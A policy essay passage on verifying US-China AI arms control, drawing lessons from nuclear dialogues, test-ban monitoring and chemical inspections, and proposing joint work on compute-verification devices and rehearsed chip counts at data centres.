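The arrangements China would accept most readily would not catch a government secretly training a dangerous model, because it could still issue statements, report minor accidents and publish reassuring test results. The usual argument for weak measures is that they prepare the way for stronger ones. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control and recommend confidence-building measures in the meantime. In a 2023 study of nuclear verification, Mauricio Baker advised governments to build an incomplete verification system early, with powers and precedents that would let them close its gaps quickly once they had the political will.

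The nuclear record is discouraging for the simplest version of this reply. After decades of laboratory visits, Track 1.5 meetings and occasional official talks, China still has no launch notification agreement with Washington, publishes no warhead total and accepts no limit on the size of its arsenal. These exchanges also ended when they ran into political trouble or failed to make progress. They may have taught some Chinese officers something and kept relations from getting worse, but these are small gains for so much effort.

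Other modest measures have lasted. Test-ban monitoring stations in China kept operating even though the treaty never took effect, and chemical weapons inspectors kept arriving while relations with Washington deteriorated. These arrangements provided equipment, trained staff and a routine, whereas the dialogues led mostly to personal contacts. The United States and the Soviet Union gained something similar from the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping later arms control agreements.

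By this standard, another exchange of views on AI risk would probably achieve as little as the nuclear dialogues did. If the two governments jointly built a cable recorder and then tried to defeat it, they would at least have a device that both understood. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a partner could plant a flaw that would let it fake compliance later, and suggest publishing the design and paying outsiders to find faults. The two governments could also rehearse a chip count at one commercial data centre in each country, much as Britain practised chemical inspections at its own military sites. China has hosted a workshop on test-ban inspections, so a rehearsal would be consistent with its record.

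The main weakness of this approach is how long it takes. Chemical inspectors had years to develop their routines, but the best AI models change every few months, and even the optimists want five years to build reliable checks on computing. If an accident frightened both governments into wanting a verified limit within a year, they would have to rely on whatever methods somebody had already developed and tested.
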